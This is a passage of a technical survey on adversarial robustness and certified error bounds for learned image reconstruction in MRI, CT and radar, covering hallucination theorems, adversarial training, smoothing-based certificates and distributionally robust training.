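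Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, build a series of theorems on this inequality. "Kernel" is another word for null space, but the theorems also cover ill-conditioned operators without one. In one theorem, a continuous map f reconstructs two images x and x′ to within η, and their measurements are at most η apart. Everywhere in some neighbourhood of Ax, the local Lipschitz constant of f is then at least

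(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η.

If the images are 1 apart and η is 0.01, this bound is 98. Adding the perturbation A(x′ − x), whose length is at most η, to the measurements of x gives those of x′, so the map returns x′ although the object was x, which is a hallucination. The same bound holds for a map that reconstructs x well but turns the nearby image x′ into something quite different.

Gottschling and colleagues call this the accuracy-stability trade-off. If a training set contains two images that the scanner barely distinguishes, driving the training error towards zero makes the network unstable. In an experiment adapted from Genzel and colleagues, they trained three copies of an unrolled network on 25,000 simulated MRI scans of ellipses, with no noise, a little noise or a lot of noise in the measurements, and attacked each copy on ten images. More noise in training made the network more stable.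 They also placed the letters "SIAM" in a test image and reconstructed it from clean measurements. Only the most stable copy failed to reproduce the letters. None of the training images contained text, so the gain in stability came with the loss of an unfamiliar detail, and a rare lesion would be unfamiliar in the same way.

The trade-off applies to pairs of images with nearly equal measurements, and a method that is still far from the limit can become both more accurate and more stable. On knee images, for example, the unrolled network of Genzel and colleagues was more accurate than total variation both with and without an attack. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, analyse the trade-off for neural networks on problems that have enough measurements but are ill-conditioned, as in the diag(1, 0.1) example.

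### False details from a stable network

A stable map can hallucinate too. Let d be a detail, such as a lesion, that the scanner hardly records, so that ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ for a small δ. Suppose that f has Lipschitz constant L and reconstructs the image with the detail, x + d, to within δ. Gottschling and colleagues prove that f also adds the detail when it is absent. For every perturbation e of length at most δ,

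‖f(Ax + e) − (x + d)‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ.

This follows because the measurements Ax + e and A(x + d) differ by at most 2δ, so the outputs differ by at most 2Lδ, and the original error adds at most δ.

This bound is tighter for more stable maps. For a detail of norm 1 and δ = 0.01, a map with L = 2 reconstructs the healthy image as something within 0.05 of the image with the lesion, so the false lesion is certain to appear. With L = 50, the bound is 1.01 and no longer implies that the lesion appears. Lowering the Lipschitz constant therefore protects against perturbations but not against this kind of error.

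To demonstrate the effect, Gottschling and colleagues trained a U-Net on about 1,200 fastMRI brain images, simulating scans that keep 20% of the Fourier samples. They added drawings of a thumb and Mickey Mouse to one training image and designed the Mickey Mouse to lie in the null space. The network learned to reproduce this image. When they simulated a scan of the same brain without the drawings, the network added the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb, which would have left a clear trace in the measurements. A CT network trained on one scan containing nearly invisible letters also added the letters to the clean version of that scan.

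The experiments are deliberately extreme. The MRI network saw this brain with the Mickey Mouse in training but never without it, and no method could have told from the measurements whether the Mickey Mouse was there. Real training sets contain many patients with and without a given lesion, and the network learns from all of them how likely the lesion is. However, the measurements could miss many such details, because an MRI scan that measures a quarter of the samples of a 256 × 256 image leaves a null space of 49,152 dimensions.

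Good test scores can't rule out these errors. Gottschling and colleagues start from any map that accurately reconstructs a finite set of images, which may include both the training and the test images. They then construct a larger class of images on which the map fails with high probability. Each added image is one of the original images plus a detail that the scanner hardly records and the map omits. Another algorithm can reconstruct the whole class, so the failure is avoidable in principle. But this algorithm needs noiseless measurements, because it identifies each image by the detail's small effect on the measurements, and a perturbation of the same size could cancel that effect. They also tailor the class to the map's weakness, and the proof does not show that real scans form such a class.

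In the newer work, Iagaru and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for this kind of hallucination. They also prove that every map that is too stable will transfer some details that are small relative to the diameter of the feasible set. The same holds for a generative model whose reconstructions all agree with the measurements and lie too close to one another. Such a model appears confident about details that the data do not determine.

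### How often random noise causes harm

Attack experiments can't show how common harmful perturbations are, and the theorems only partly answer this question. Antun and colleagues had already inferred from an experiment that harmful perturbations have a probability above zero. Gottschling and colleagues prove this for every continuous map that meets the conditions of their instability theorem, and for any random noise whose probability density is positive everywhere. They also prove that Gaussian noise with a mean of length at most η can be chosen so that it is harmful with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

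These results are weaker than Gottschling and colleagues' phrase "not rare events" suggests. The proof of the high-probability result uses noise whose mean is the harmful perturbation itself and whose variance is tiny, so the noise is essentially an attack. For noise with zero mean, the probability of failure can be minute. Suppose a network fails whenever the noise reaches a length t in one particular direction, and the scanner takes 10,000 real-valued measurements. Gaussian noise with a total length of 10t has a standard deviation of 0.1t in each direction, so a failure would be a ten-sigma event with a probability of about 10⁻²³. If the total length is 100t, the standard deviation is t and the network fails on about one scan in six. Whether such failures matter in practice depends on the noise level and the number of harmful directions, which the theorems leave unspecified.

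Failures did occur in the accompanying experiments. Zero-mean Gaussian noise made Deep MRI remove a feature from a heart scan. AUTOMAP produced severe artefacts when the noise was centred on a perturbation computed for a different image. The AUTOMAP case is relevant to real devices because a miscalibrated detector adds a similar error to every patient's scan, although that error would have to resemble a harmful perturbation by chance. Both examples were selected, so they do not show how often such failures occur.

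### What adversarial training can change

When the scanner only weakly records a difference between two images, the budget ε determines whether adversarial training keeps or suppresses it, as in the linear analysis. The subspace model of Krainovic and colleagues has an exact formula for the resulting loss of clean accuracy. Gottschling and colleagues accept that adversarial training may counteract some of the mechanisms they describe, but object that it introduces the difficulty of choosing the regularisation parameter. A budget smaller than the real disturbances leaves the network unstable, while a larger one makes it discard details that the scanner did record.

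Adversarial training offers no such choice for differences in the null space, because they don't involve perturbing the measurements. Gottschling and colleagues prove that training can miss the best possible map in this case. Suppose the realistic images include x and x + z, where z lies in the null space and has norm ½, but the training set contains only x. A network with zero training error returns x for both and has an error of ½ on x + z. Returning x + z/2 would limit the error to ¼ on both images. Searching for harmful perturbations of x's measurements does not help, since nothing in the training data indicates that x + z exists. Adding x + z to the training set does help, and if both images occur equally often, even ordinary training on squared error leads to the midpoint.

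Reconstruction also differs from classification in that the best image for an ambiguous pair need not appear in any training example. A classifier's training labels, by contrast, are values of the function it should learn.

Gottschling and colleagues also examine two popular remedies. One forces the reconstruction to agree with the measurements, so that Af(y) = y, and the other trains the network on several sampling patterns. They conclude that neither prevents the failures in their theorems. Any detail in the null space of A can be added to or removed from an image without changing its measurements.

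### Images that sparsity makes recoverable

These limits all require two realistic images that are far apart but have nearly equal measurements, so they don't apply under an assumption about the images that rules out such pairs. Suppose all images are multiples of (0.6, 0.8) and the device records only the first pixel, as in the earlier example. Two images whose measurements are 2ε apart then differ by at most 2ε/0.6, so the two-image argument can't prove that the error must exceed half that distance, about 1.67ε.

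Compressed sensing, a theory of recovering images from few measurements, makes a weaker assumption: the image is sparse, with at most s nonzero coefficients in some basis, but which ones are nonzero is unknown. Suppose an image has three pixels, at most one of them nonzero, and a device measures x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃. The device's null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1). A first pixel of brightness a gives the measurements (a, 0), a second pixel gives (0, a), and a third gives (a, a), so the two measurements identify the image. Across all such images, the ratio of image distance to measurement distance is at most 1.62. Assuming sparsity is enough here because the null space contains no sparse images. It would not be enough for a device that ignores the third pixel, because its null space consists of images in which only that pixel is bright.

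The robust null space property generalises this example. Let H be the transform in which the images are sparse, such as a wavelet transform, which describes an image by its details at different scales, and assume that H preserves lengths. For any coefficients c, pick up to s of them, call these c_S, and call the others c_R. The property requires that

‖c_S‖₂ ≤ (ρ/√s) ‖c_R‖₁ + γ ‖AH*c‖₂,

where ρ is less than 1, H* is the inverse of H, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. If the image belongs to the null space, the last term vanishes, and no s coefficients can dominate the rest.

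It follows that two sparse images cannot be far apart if their measurements are close. Their difference has at most 2s nonzero coefficients. Let c_S be the s largest. The sum of the absolute values of the others is at most √s times their Euclidean norm, which is no larger than that of c_S. The property then gives ‖c_S‖₂ ≤ ρ‖c_S‖₂ + γ‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖₂, and therefore

‖x₁ − x₂‖₂ ≤ √2 γ/(1 − ρ) · ‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖₂.

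With ρ = 0.5 and γ = 1, the factor is 2.83, so an attacker with budget ε can use the two-image argument to force an error of at most 2.83ε.

A practical algorithm comes close to this limit. Among all images z with ‖Az − y‖₂ ≤ ε, it picks the one with the smallest ‖Hz‖₁. For every image x and every perturbation within the budget, the error of this reconstruction is at most

C₁ σ_s(Hx)/√s + C₂ ε,

where σ_s(Hx) is the distance, in the sum of absolute values, from the image's coefficients to the nearest s-sparse set. The constants depend only on ρ and γ. Gottschling and colleagues use this bound to show that sparse regularisation generally avoids the failures in their theorems. If it reconstructs both x and x + d well and the scanner hardly records d, then d must be small.

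The guarantee depends on the forward operator as well as the image. Random measurements have the null space property with high probability once there are enough of them, but checking it for a particular large matrix is computationally intractable in general. The guarantee also offers little for images that are far from sparse. In the three-pixel example, the image (1, 1, 0) has the same measurements as (0, 0, 1), so the algorithm replaces two bright pixels with one in a different place. Gottschling and colleagues do not count such errors as hallucinations, because nobody should expect the method to work outside its image class. That distinction offers little reassurance to a doctor, who doesn't know whether a patient's scan belongs to the class. More practically, Gottschling and colleagues argue that sparse methods tend to fail in recognisable ways, producing unnatural wavelet patterns rather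 than plausible anatomy.

### Networks with a stability guarantee

Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen showed in 2022 that neural networks can have similar guarantees. Their FIRENETs (fast iterative restarted networks) are unrolled networks whose layers carry out the steps of a sparse-recovery algorithm, with restarts that speed up convergence. Halving the algorithm's remaining error takes only a fixed number of extra layers. According to *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), the construction accounts for the null space by design, and its guarantee assumes sparsity in levels, which limits the number of large wavelet coefficients separately at each scale. This condition suits MRI scans, which usually sample coarse patterns densely and fine ones sparsely.

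The guarantee for FIRENETs comes from the sparsity assumption and the forward operator, so they are only as accurate as sparse regularisation allows. On real scans, ordinary trained networks usually do better because they learn more about anatomy, but no comparable proof covers that extra knowledge.

Even when a stable and accurate network exists, training may be unable to find it. Colbrook and colleagues construct problems where no training algorithm can compute a network accurate to K digits with a probability above one half. On the same problems, some algorithm reaches K − 1 digits but needs arbitrarily many training examples, while K − 2 digits require only a few. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that, on many simple classification tasks, training a network of fixed architecture gives an inaccurate or unstable classifier, although one that is both accurate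 and stable exists. In reconstruction, the same difficulty arises only if no two very different realistic images have nearly equal measurements, because otherwise there is no accurate and stable map for adversarial training to find.

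## Proved error bounds for trained networks

Attacks and impossibility proofs give lower bounds on the worst-case error, but anyone relying on a particular network needs an upper bound. A certificate is a proved upper bound on the error that holds for every perturbation within a budget. Adversarial training does not provide a certificate by itself, because its search may miss the worst perturbation.

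### Certificates from the Lipschitz constant

The simplest certificate uses the Lipschitz constant L of the reconstruction map f. A perturbation of length at most ε changes the output by at most Lε, so

‖f(y + e) − x‖ ≤ ‖f(y) − x‖ + Lε.

Squaring both sides and averaging over images shows that the robust risk is at most (√R + Lε)², where R is the standard risk. For example, if R = 0.04, L = 5 and ε = 0.1, no attack of size at most ε can raise the average squared error above (0.2 + 0.5)² = 0.49.

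For a linear map, L is the largest amplification factor, which is easy to compute. For a deep network, the exact constant is usually too hard to compute, and the standard substitute is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which can be far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies two numbers by 10 and 1, and the next multiplies them by 1 and 10. The product of the constants is 100, but together the layers magnify every input by exactly 10. In unrolled networks, the overestimate grows with the number of steps. If each step can magnify a change by at most 1.5, the product is 58 after ten steps and 3,325 after twenty, even if the steps imitate an algorithm that converges.

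An exact value of L can still give a loose certificate because L measures only the amplification in the worst direction. Exact inversion of diag(1, 0.1) has L = 10, so for a perturbation of length 0.2 the certified error bound is 2. If the perturbation affects only the first measurement, the actual error is 0.2.

Engineers can also train a network with a built-in limit on L, a common approach for classifiers. If the score of the predicted class exceeds every other score by m, and no difference between scores can change by more than K times the length of the perturbation, then no perturbation shorter than m/K can change the label. Dividing all scores by ten leaves m/K unchanged, so a small Lipschitz constant is not an obstacle in itself. A reconstruction network cannot be rescaled this way, because its output has to match the scale of the image and because accuracy on an ill-conditioned problem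 requires a large L. Even for classifiers, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) report in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that the best methods of this kind tend to underfit their training data, and that adding capacity under a strict Lipschitz limit has proved difficult.

### Certifying a label by majority vote

Randomised smoothing avoids the Lipschitz constant of the network altogether. To classify an image, one adds many random draws of Gaussian noise to it, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. Suppose that a share p of the noisy copies gets this label. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance of at most ε, the share is still at least

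Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label wins the vote as long as this share exceeds one half, which is the case for every ε below σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified distance is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula works because the distributions of noisy copies around the original and shifted images overlap, so a small shift cannot move much probability out of the region where the classifier returns the label, whatever the region's shape. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the guarantee is tight. It also notes that the guarantee requires no assumptions about the classifier's architecture and applies to networks of any size.

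Majority voting cannot be applied directly to image reconstruction, because two noisy copies of the same scan practically never give exactly the same image, so there is no most frequent one. Krainovic and colleagues explain that the majority label in classification is the answer that minimises the expected number of mistakes over the noisy copies. When squared error replaces the number of mistakes, the best answer is the average of the reconstructions, which gives a linear map no protection.

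Averaging gives only a weak guarantee for a network with bounded output. If every pixel lies between 0 and 1 and the budget is ε = 2σ, the average can change by at most 0.68√n, where n is the number of output values. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, this bound is 19.0, while any two such images are at most √784 = 28 apart.

### Center smoothing

Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, recover a useful guarantee for images by asking a yes-or-no question about each output, namely whether it lies within a distance r of a chosen image. The formula for the vote applies to any such question. Their method works as follows:

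1. Add Gaussian noise to the measurements 10,000 times and reconstruct an image from each noisy copy.
2. Return the reconstruction with the smallest median distance to the others. A second batch of 10,000 copies checks that it is central enough, and otherwise the method abstains.
3. Reconstruct from a million further noisy copies and record how far each result is from the returned image.
4. Choose r large enough that a required share of these results lies within r of the returned image. For ε = 2σ, the share is about 98.5%.

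With a probability of 99%, no perturbation of length at most ε can then change the output by more than 3r.

The required share is high enough that the ball of radius r still contains more than half of the results after any perturbation within the budget. The smoothed output for the perturbed measurements is the centre of a second ball, which contains half of the new results. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so the balls share a point and the distance between their centres is at most the sum of their radii. If both centres were the best possible ones, this sum would be at most 2r. Finding the best centre is NP-complete for general distances, so step 2 uses a shortcut that can double the second radius, which gives 3r.

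The method works with almost any measure of distance between images, including some that match human perception better than squared error does. It also does not require a bounded output, because a few extreme reconstructions can shift an average considerably but hardly affect the centre.

Kumar and Goldstein tested it on the reconstruction of handwritten digits and small colour photographs from 256 simulated random measurements, with the perturbation applied to the measurements. The base network applied the pseudo-inverse of A, then cleaned up the result. They certified fifty test images for each perturbation budget from 0.2 to 1. With distances measured in the Euclidean norm, the certified change was smaller than the bound for averaging at every budget. It grew with the budget and was larger when the base network had trained without noise. Their main results use total variation distance,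 which is the total variation of the difference between two images. This distance is zero if one image is uniformly brighter than the other, so those certificates don't limit uniform shifts in brightness.

The certificate is looser when more noise passes through the network. If a network simply returns its 256 measurements, a perturbation of size ε changes its output by exactly ε, but the noisy outputs lie about 16σ from their centre. Even with the ideal factor of 2, the certified change at ε = 2σ is about 17ε. A network that suppresses the noise has a smaller r, which is probably why training with noise improved the certificates.

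The minimum total noise also grows with the number of measurements. With a million copies, the share required in step 4 exceeds 100% at ε = 3σ, so σ must be more than a third of ε. This noise is added to every measurement, so its total length is σ times the square root of the number of measurements. For the simulated MRI scans of ellipses that Genzel and colleagues attacked, with 21,882 real-valued measurements, a certificate against perturbations of 1% of the signal would need random noise about 49% as large as the signal, and the network would have to reconstruct a good image from data that noisy.

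Computation time is another obstacle. Certification took one to three minutes per example for the small networks in the tests. A million runs of a network that needs one second per scan would take more than eleven days. The smoothed unrolled networks of *SMUG* average only ten noisy copies in each step. This improves robustness in experiments, but ten copies are far too few for such a certificate.

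Even a tight certificate bounds only how much a perturbation can change the output, not how far the output is from the true image. For example, a map that returns the same image for every patient has a perfect certificate, with r = 0. Bounding the total error requires adding the error on clean measurements, which is unknown for a new patient. The certificate also can't rule out hallucinations from the null space, since these can occur without any perturbation.

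### Purifying the input

Other certified defences clean the input of an existing network without retraining it. Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and colleagues developed for classifiers, puts a denoiser in front of the network so that smoothing works even if the network was not trained on noisy data. *Robust width* (Peck and Goossens, 2024) instead purifies the input using a compressed sensing property of the same name. This property means, roughly, that any image change that barely affects the measurements must be spread over many coefficients, so it cannot resemble a difference between sparse images. The method has theoretical robustness guarantees for approximately sparse images.

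*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, also co-authored by Peck, calls for provably correct defences or detectors for MRI and proposes both approaches as starting points. The paper's reason for optimism is that MRI has a known forward operator, which allows the use of compressed sensing results that have no counterpart for classifiers in general. However, purification alone cannot complete the proof, because some difference between the clean and purified inputs always remains, and the resulting error depends on how strongly the network magnifies it.

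### Perturbing the law of the measurements

The certificates above give every scan the same perturbation budget, whereas distributionally robust training limits the average perturbation. The adversary may replace the distribution of the training data with any distribution close to it, and the network trains against the worst one. The usual measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the average is taken over squared distances, the budget ε limits the mean squared distance that training examples move.

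An adversary with 1,000 scans and ε = 0.01 can thus move every measurement vector by 0.1, or move one by √10 ≈ 3.2 and leave the rest alone. The allowed attacks include all those in the robust risk with a length limit of √ε per scan, and many more.

In the standard version, the adversary can change both the measurements and the true images. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this does not match the physics of a scanner. Its adversary can change only the distribution of the measurements given the image, while the distribution of images stays fixed. This covers Gaussian noise of unknown strength, the photon-counting noise of low-dose CT, and errors in the forward operator. Operator errors are included because a device with operator A′ instead of A produces different measurements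 of the same image.

For every reconstruction map f with Lipschitz constant L and standard risk R, they prove that the mean squared error under the worst such law is at most

(√R + L√ε)².

The proof begins by replacing the search over all distributions with a search over a single number λ ≥ 0, a price per unit of squared distance. This step is known as strong duality. The worst-case error equals the minimum over λ of

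λε + E [ max over v of ( ‖f(v) − x‖² − λ‖v − y‖² ) ],

where v is the measurement vector that the adversary puts in place of y. If r is the error on y and t the distance from y to v, the Lipschitz constant limits the inner maximum to the largest value of (r + Lt)² − λt². For λ > L², this value is r²λ/(λ − L²). Its average over the data is Rλ/(λ − L²), and the best price is λ = L² + L√(R/ε), which gives the bound.

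With R = 0.04, L = 5 and ε = 0.01, the bound is smallest when the multiplier is 35. The first term is then 35 × 0.01 = 0.35, the second is 0.04 × 35/10 = 0.14, and the bound is 0.49. If the adversary may also change the images, √(1 + L²) replaces L and the bound rises to 0.504. If the adversary may change only the images, the bound doesn't depend on L and is (√R + √ε)² = 0.09.

The bound is the same as the Lipschitz certificate, with √ε in place of the perturbation length. The new result is that it also holds for the larger set of attacks. For a linear map that predicts a single value, the bound is exact. In that case the adversary divides the budget among scans in proportion to their existing errors, so a scan with three times the error gets a perturbation three times as long. A separate limit for each scan prevents this, which is why robust training did not exactly match a penalty on the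 map in the linear analysis.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Perturbation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization for Inverse Problems* (2025), covered only Gaussian noise of unknown variance. It proved only a weak form of the duality, which gives an upper bound on the worst case but not its exact value.

Keeping the images fixed lowers the standard error bound least for ill-conditioned problems, where a lower bound would matter most. Van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues computed the standard and new bounds for two hand-built inverses with ε = 1 and compared their square roots. For a diagonal operator with L = 1.05, the new bound was 27.6% lower. For an approximate inverse of heat diffusion with L = 1.21, it was only 3.9% lower, because that inverse already had a large error without any perturbation. Ill-conditioned problems require a large L, and as L grows, 1 + L² and L² become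 nearly equal. At L = 100, the 27.6% gap would shrink to 0.005%.

### What the bound gives for a wrong forward operator

Suppose engineers assume A = diag(1, 0.1) and use exact inversion, so that L = 10 and R = 0, and that each pixel has a mean square of 1. If the device's real operator is diag(1, 0.12), the second measurement is off by 0.02 times the second pixel's value, and the mean squared change in the measurements is 0.0004. The bound is (10 × 0.02)² = 0.04. The second pixel comes out 20% too large, so the actual mean squared error is also 0.04 and the bound is exact.

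If the real operator is diag(1.02, 0.1) instead, the measurements change by the same amount and the bound is again 0.04, but the actual error is only 0.0004 because the error in the device now lies in a direction that the inversion does not magnify. A bound that uses only L and the size of the change is the same in both cases, even though engineers often know which parts of a device are likely to be miscalibrated.

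### Deblurring and CT experiments

To train a network, van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues do not minimise the bound itself, since they would need the Lipschitz constant. They use a smoothed form of the Wasserstein distance that leads to a practical training loss. For each image x, the method draws several noisy measurement vectors v around Ax, with standard deviation δ, and combines their squared errors as

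λδ log E [ exp( ‖f(v) − x‖² / (λδ) ) ].

The combined loss lies between the average and the maximum of the squared errors on the noisy copies. If two copies have squared errors of 1 and 3, it is 2.05 for λδ = 10, close to the average, and 2.93 for λδ = 0.1, close to the maximum. The method is therefore a compromise between jittering and adversarial training. However, it draws only four or five copies at a time, and random perturbations rarely point in harmful directions, so the most damaging one is usually much milder than the worst that a gradient search would find. Training also has to be repeated for several values of λ.

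In a first test with a linear map, the task was to recover sums of five or ten sine waves, sampled at 64 points, from their running integrals. The trained inverse had as many large singular values as there were sine waves, and the rest dropped sharply, so it had learned to discard the directions that contain only noise, much as the linear analysis predicts. It performed about as well as Tikhonov regularisation at low noise, and its error grew far more slowly than Tikhonov's as the noise increased.

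The main deblurring test used 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, with 25,000 training pairs and a Gaussian blur of variance 1, cut off at 5 × 5 pixels. The robust U-Net trained with δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, and the ordinary U-Net trained on squared error, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15 on its measurements. The robust network had a lower error at higher noise levels, and its output changed less when the input changed randomly. It also did better on Poisson noise without retraining.

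They then tested both networks on four blurs that neither had seen in training:

- Gaussian blurs with standard deviations of 2 and 3 pixels, over areas of 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 pixels
- an elongated Gaussian blur with standard deviations of 5 pixels in one direction and 0.5 in the other
- a motion blur 9 pixels long, which removes some wave patterns completely

The robust network had a lower error on all of them. This is the most direct evidence that the method helps with errors in the forward operator, although it comes from small, simple images. On 32 × 32 colour photographs, the two networks were equally accurate at low noise. As the noise grew, the ordinary network began to produce artefacts and hallucinations, while the robust one still returned coherent images.

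The noise in these tests far exceeded the nominal training budget. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each of 784 pixels has a mean squared length of 17.6, compared with ε = 1 in training. The budget therefore does not explain the good results at high noise, which are an empirical finding about how the network generalises.

The budget did have the expected effect in a test with a plain four-layer network, trained once with ε = 10⁻⁶ and once with ε = 1,000. The small budget gave more faithful digits at low noise, and the large one gave smoother digits that were more robust at high noise. Letting the adversary also change the images made very little difference on digits, as the bounds predict for a large L.

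For CT, van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues used 2DeteCT, a dataset of scans from a real laboratory scanner. Each scan has 3,600 angles and 956 detector pixels, and each image has 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. They used a U-Net to remove errors from filtered back-projections, with 3,500 scans for training and 750 for testing, and simulated lower radiation doses by adding Poisson noise to the measured data. They trained the ordinary network at a dose of 1,000 photons per measurement and the robust one with ε = 0.1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.002, measured relative to the unobstructed beam.

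At 1,000 photons, where the random error of an unobstructed ray is about 3%, the two networks performed similarly. At lower doses, down to 30 photons and an error of about 18%, the robust network was more accurate, and its lead grew as the dose fell. However, the ordinary network was less sensitive to small random changes in its input. Van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues think this is probably because it returned a similar blurred image for every input. A small Lipschitz constant is therefore of little use unless R is also small.

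The choice of baseline weakens the comparison. The ordinary network was trained at a single dose and then tested at doses up to 33 times lower. A network trained with jittering at a tuned noise level, which Krainovic and colleagues found to be important, would have been a stronger baseline. None of the networks was tested against a gradient-based attack, so the experiments support better robustness to random noise and to moderate errors in the forward operator, but they do not test the worst-case claim that motivates the method.

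### From training scans to new scans

The bound uses R, the average error over all images the scanner will ever measure, while training measures the error on a finite set. A network can withstand attacks on its training scans and still fail under attack on new ones. *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks* (Kouni, 2025) gives the first theoretical limit on the gap between training error and R under attack for an unrolled network.

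The network, ADMM-DAD, imitates an algorithm for compressed sensing. It learns one transform W, in which the images should be sparse, and uses it in every layer. W has N rows, which may be many more than the number of pixels n. Kouni considers a one-step attack, which moves the measurements by a distance ε along the gradient of the squared error. With s training examples and L layers (here L is not a Lipschitz constant), the gap between the error under attack on the training set and the expected error under attack on new data grows roughly as

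√( N L log(1 + ε) / s ).

The argument estimates how many essentially different networks the training could have produced. Kouni first bounds how much the output under attack can change when W changes slightly, which is difficult because the attack also depends on W. This bound grows exponentially with the number of layers L and linearly with ε. It determines how finely one must sample the possible transforms so that every network is close to a sampled one. The gap depends on the logarithm of the number of sampled transforms, so the exponential growth in L becomes linear. Earlier bounds for general networks grow linearly with ε and can grow exponentially with L.

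The simplified formula cannot hold for very small ε. Networks do better on their training data than on new data even without an attack, but the formula gives no such gap at ε = 0. The full theorem has a term that remains at ε = 0. The theorem also assumes that the gradient used by the attack never gets close to zero.

Kouni tested the theorem on greyscale versions of two sets of 32 × 32 images, using a quarter as many simulated random measurements as pixels. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for ten-layer networks trained and tested with the same attack size. ISTA-net is another unrolled network. Its learned transform is orthogonal, so it has no extra rows.

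| Network | Attack size ε | Clean test error | Test error under attack | Gap between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM-DAD | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.000018 |
| ADMM-DAD | 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.000041 |
| ADMM-DAD | 1 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.000116 |
| ISTA-net | 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.0070 |
| ISTA-net | 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.0055 |
| ISTA-net | 1 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.0015 |

The theorem is useful for predicting how the gap grows with ε, but not as a numerical guarantee. From ε = 0.01 to ε = 1, the formula predicts that ADMM-DAD's gap grows by a factor of 8.3, and the measured factor is 6.4. A ten-step attack, which the theorem does not cover, produced similar growth. With N = 10,240, ten layers, 50,000 training images and ε = 1, the formula gives about 1.2 before multiplying by the constants, while the measured gap is 0.0001.

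A network can have a small gap and still reconstruct images poorly. ISTA-net's gap is smallest at ε = 1, where its error under attack is almost five times as large as at ε = 0.1. Its error at ε = 1 is the same with and without the attack, so the network's output probably no longer depends on the measurements, as with the robust denoiser that returns an empty image. The bound on the gap grows with the number of rows N, but in Kouni's experiments, a larger N lowered the test error both on clean data and under attack.

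### Comparing the bounds

All of these results measure perturbations of the measurements in the Euclidean norm, but they limit different quantities.

| Result | What it limits | Perturbations it covers | Data in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz certificate | Squared error, averaged over images | Any change of length up to ε in each scan | None needed, if L and R are known |
| Kumar and Goldstein | Change in one output, with 99% probability | Any change of length up to ε in that scan | Simulated measurements of digits and small photographs |
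| Van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues | Squared error, averaged over images | Any change in the law of the measurements with mean squared length up to ε | Simulated blur, and real CT scans with simulated low doses |
| Kouni | Gap between training error and expected error under attack | One-step attacks of length ε | Simulated measurements of small photographs |

Van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues used data from a real device only in the CT experiment, where they tested the trained network but not the numerical value of the bound. A useful value would be hard to obtain because it requires a reliable Lipschitz constant for a U-Net combined with filtered back-projection.

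The choice of norm also matters in practice. Gandikota and colleagues' attacks on low-dose CT could change every measurement by 0.01. In a scan with 3,600 × 956 measurements, such a change can have a Euclidean norm of 18.6, so a Euclidean certificate would have to cover perturbations of that size to exclude similar attacks.

An average also gives little information about a single patient. A bound of 0.49 on the mean squared error allows a squared error of 49 for one patient in a hundred if everyone else's image is perfect. Center smoothing does give a guarantee for an individual scan, but only for the stability of its image.

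## Radar experiments with measured signals

The error bounds for trained networks all depend on the perturbation budget ε. For CT and MRI, its size is largely a guess, because few people can tamper with a scanner's raw data. But a radar measures radio waves, so anyone with a transmitter nearby can add a signal to its measurements without touching the device. Military jammers have done this for decades. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) describes equipment from the 1990s that stores a radar's pulses and replays altered copies, which appear as false targets. Dorje and colleagues applied gradient-based attacks to radars that produce detailed images at close range, like those at airport checkpoints.

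### A limit on power instead of visibility

With a transmitter near the scene, the measurements become

y = Ax + e + noise,

where e is the contribution of the transmitter. It has one complex value for each antenna position, and the model lets the attacker choose every value freely.

An attacker who alters a photograph usually has to keep the change too small to notice, but raw radar data look like noise to a person, so e can be large as long as the final image looks plausible. The practical limit is the transmitter's power, which is proportional to the squared length of e. A limit on the total power over all antenna positions is therefore a Euclidean budget, and a separate limit for each position is a maximum-norm budget. A limit only on the average power over many scans would resemble the budget in distributionally robust training.

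Dorje and colleagues state the budget as the ratio of the attack's power to the power of the radar's transmitted signal. The CT and MRI studies instead compare e with the measurements, so their percentages can't be compared directly with this ratio. The results for back-projection, which computes A*y, allow a rough conversion. The attack that makes this algorithm return a blank image with the least power is e = −Ax, which cancels the echo. Without a power limit, the search produced an almost perfectly blank image at an average ratio of 0.061. The echo therefore seems to have about 6% of the transmitted signal's power, and a ratio of 0.1 allows an e about 1.3 times as long as Ax. The strongest attacks of Genzel and colleagues on simulated MRI scans were 8% as long as the measurements.

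How strongly a transmitter can interfere with the measurements depends on its position. An echo travels out and back, so its amplitude falls with the square of the distance, while the amplitude of a signal sent straight to the antenna is inversely proportional to the distance. If an attacker is next to the object and both move twice as far away, e doubles relative to Ax. Dorje and colleagues' formula for e omits how the attacker's signal weakens with distance, so their power ratios don't translate directly into the specifications of a real transmitter.

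### Ten algorithms at a tenth of the sensing power

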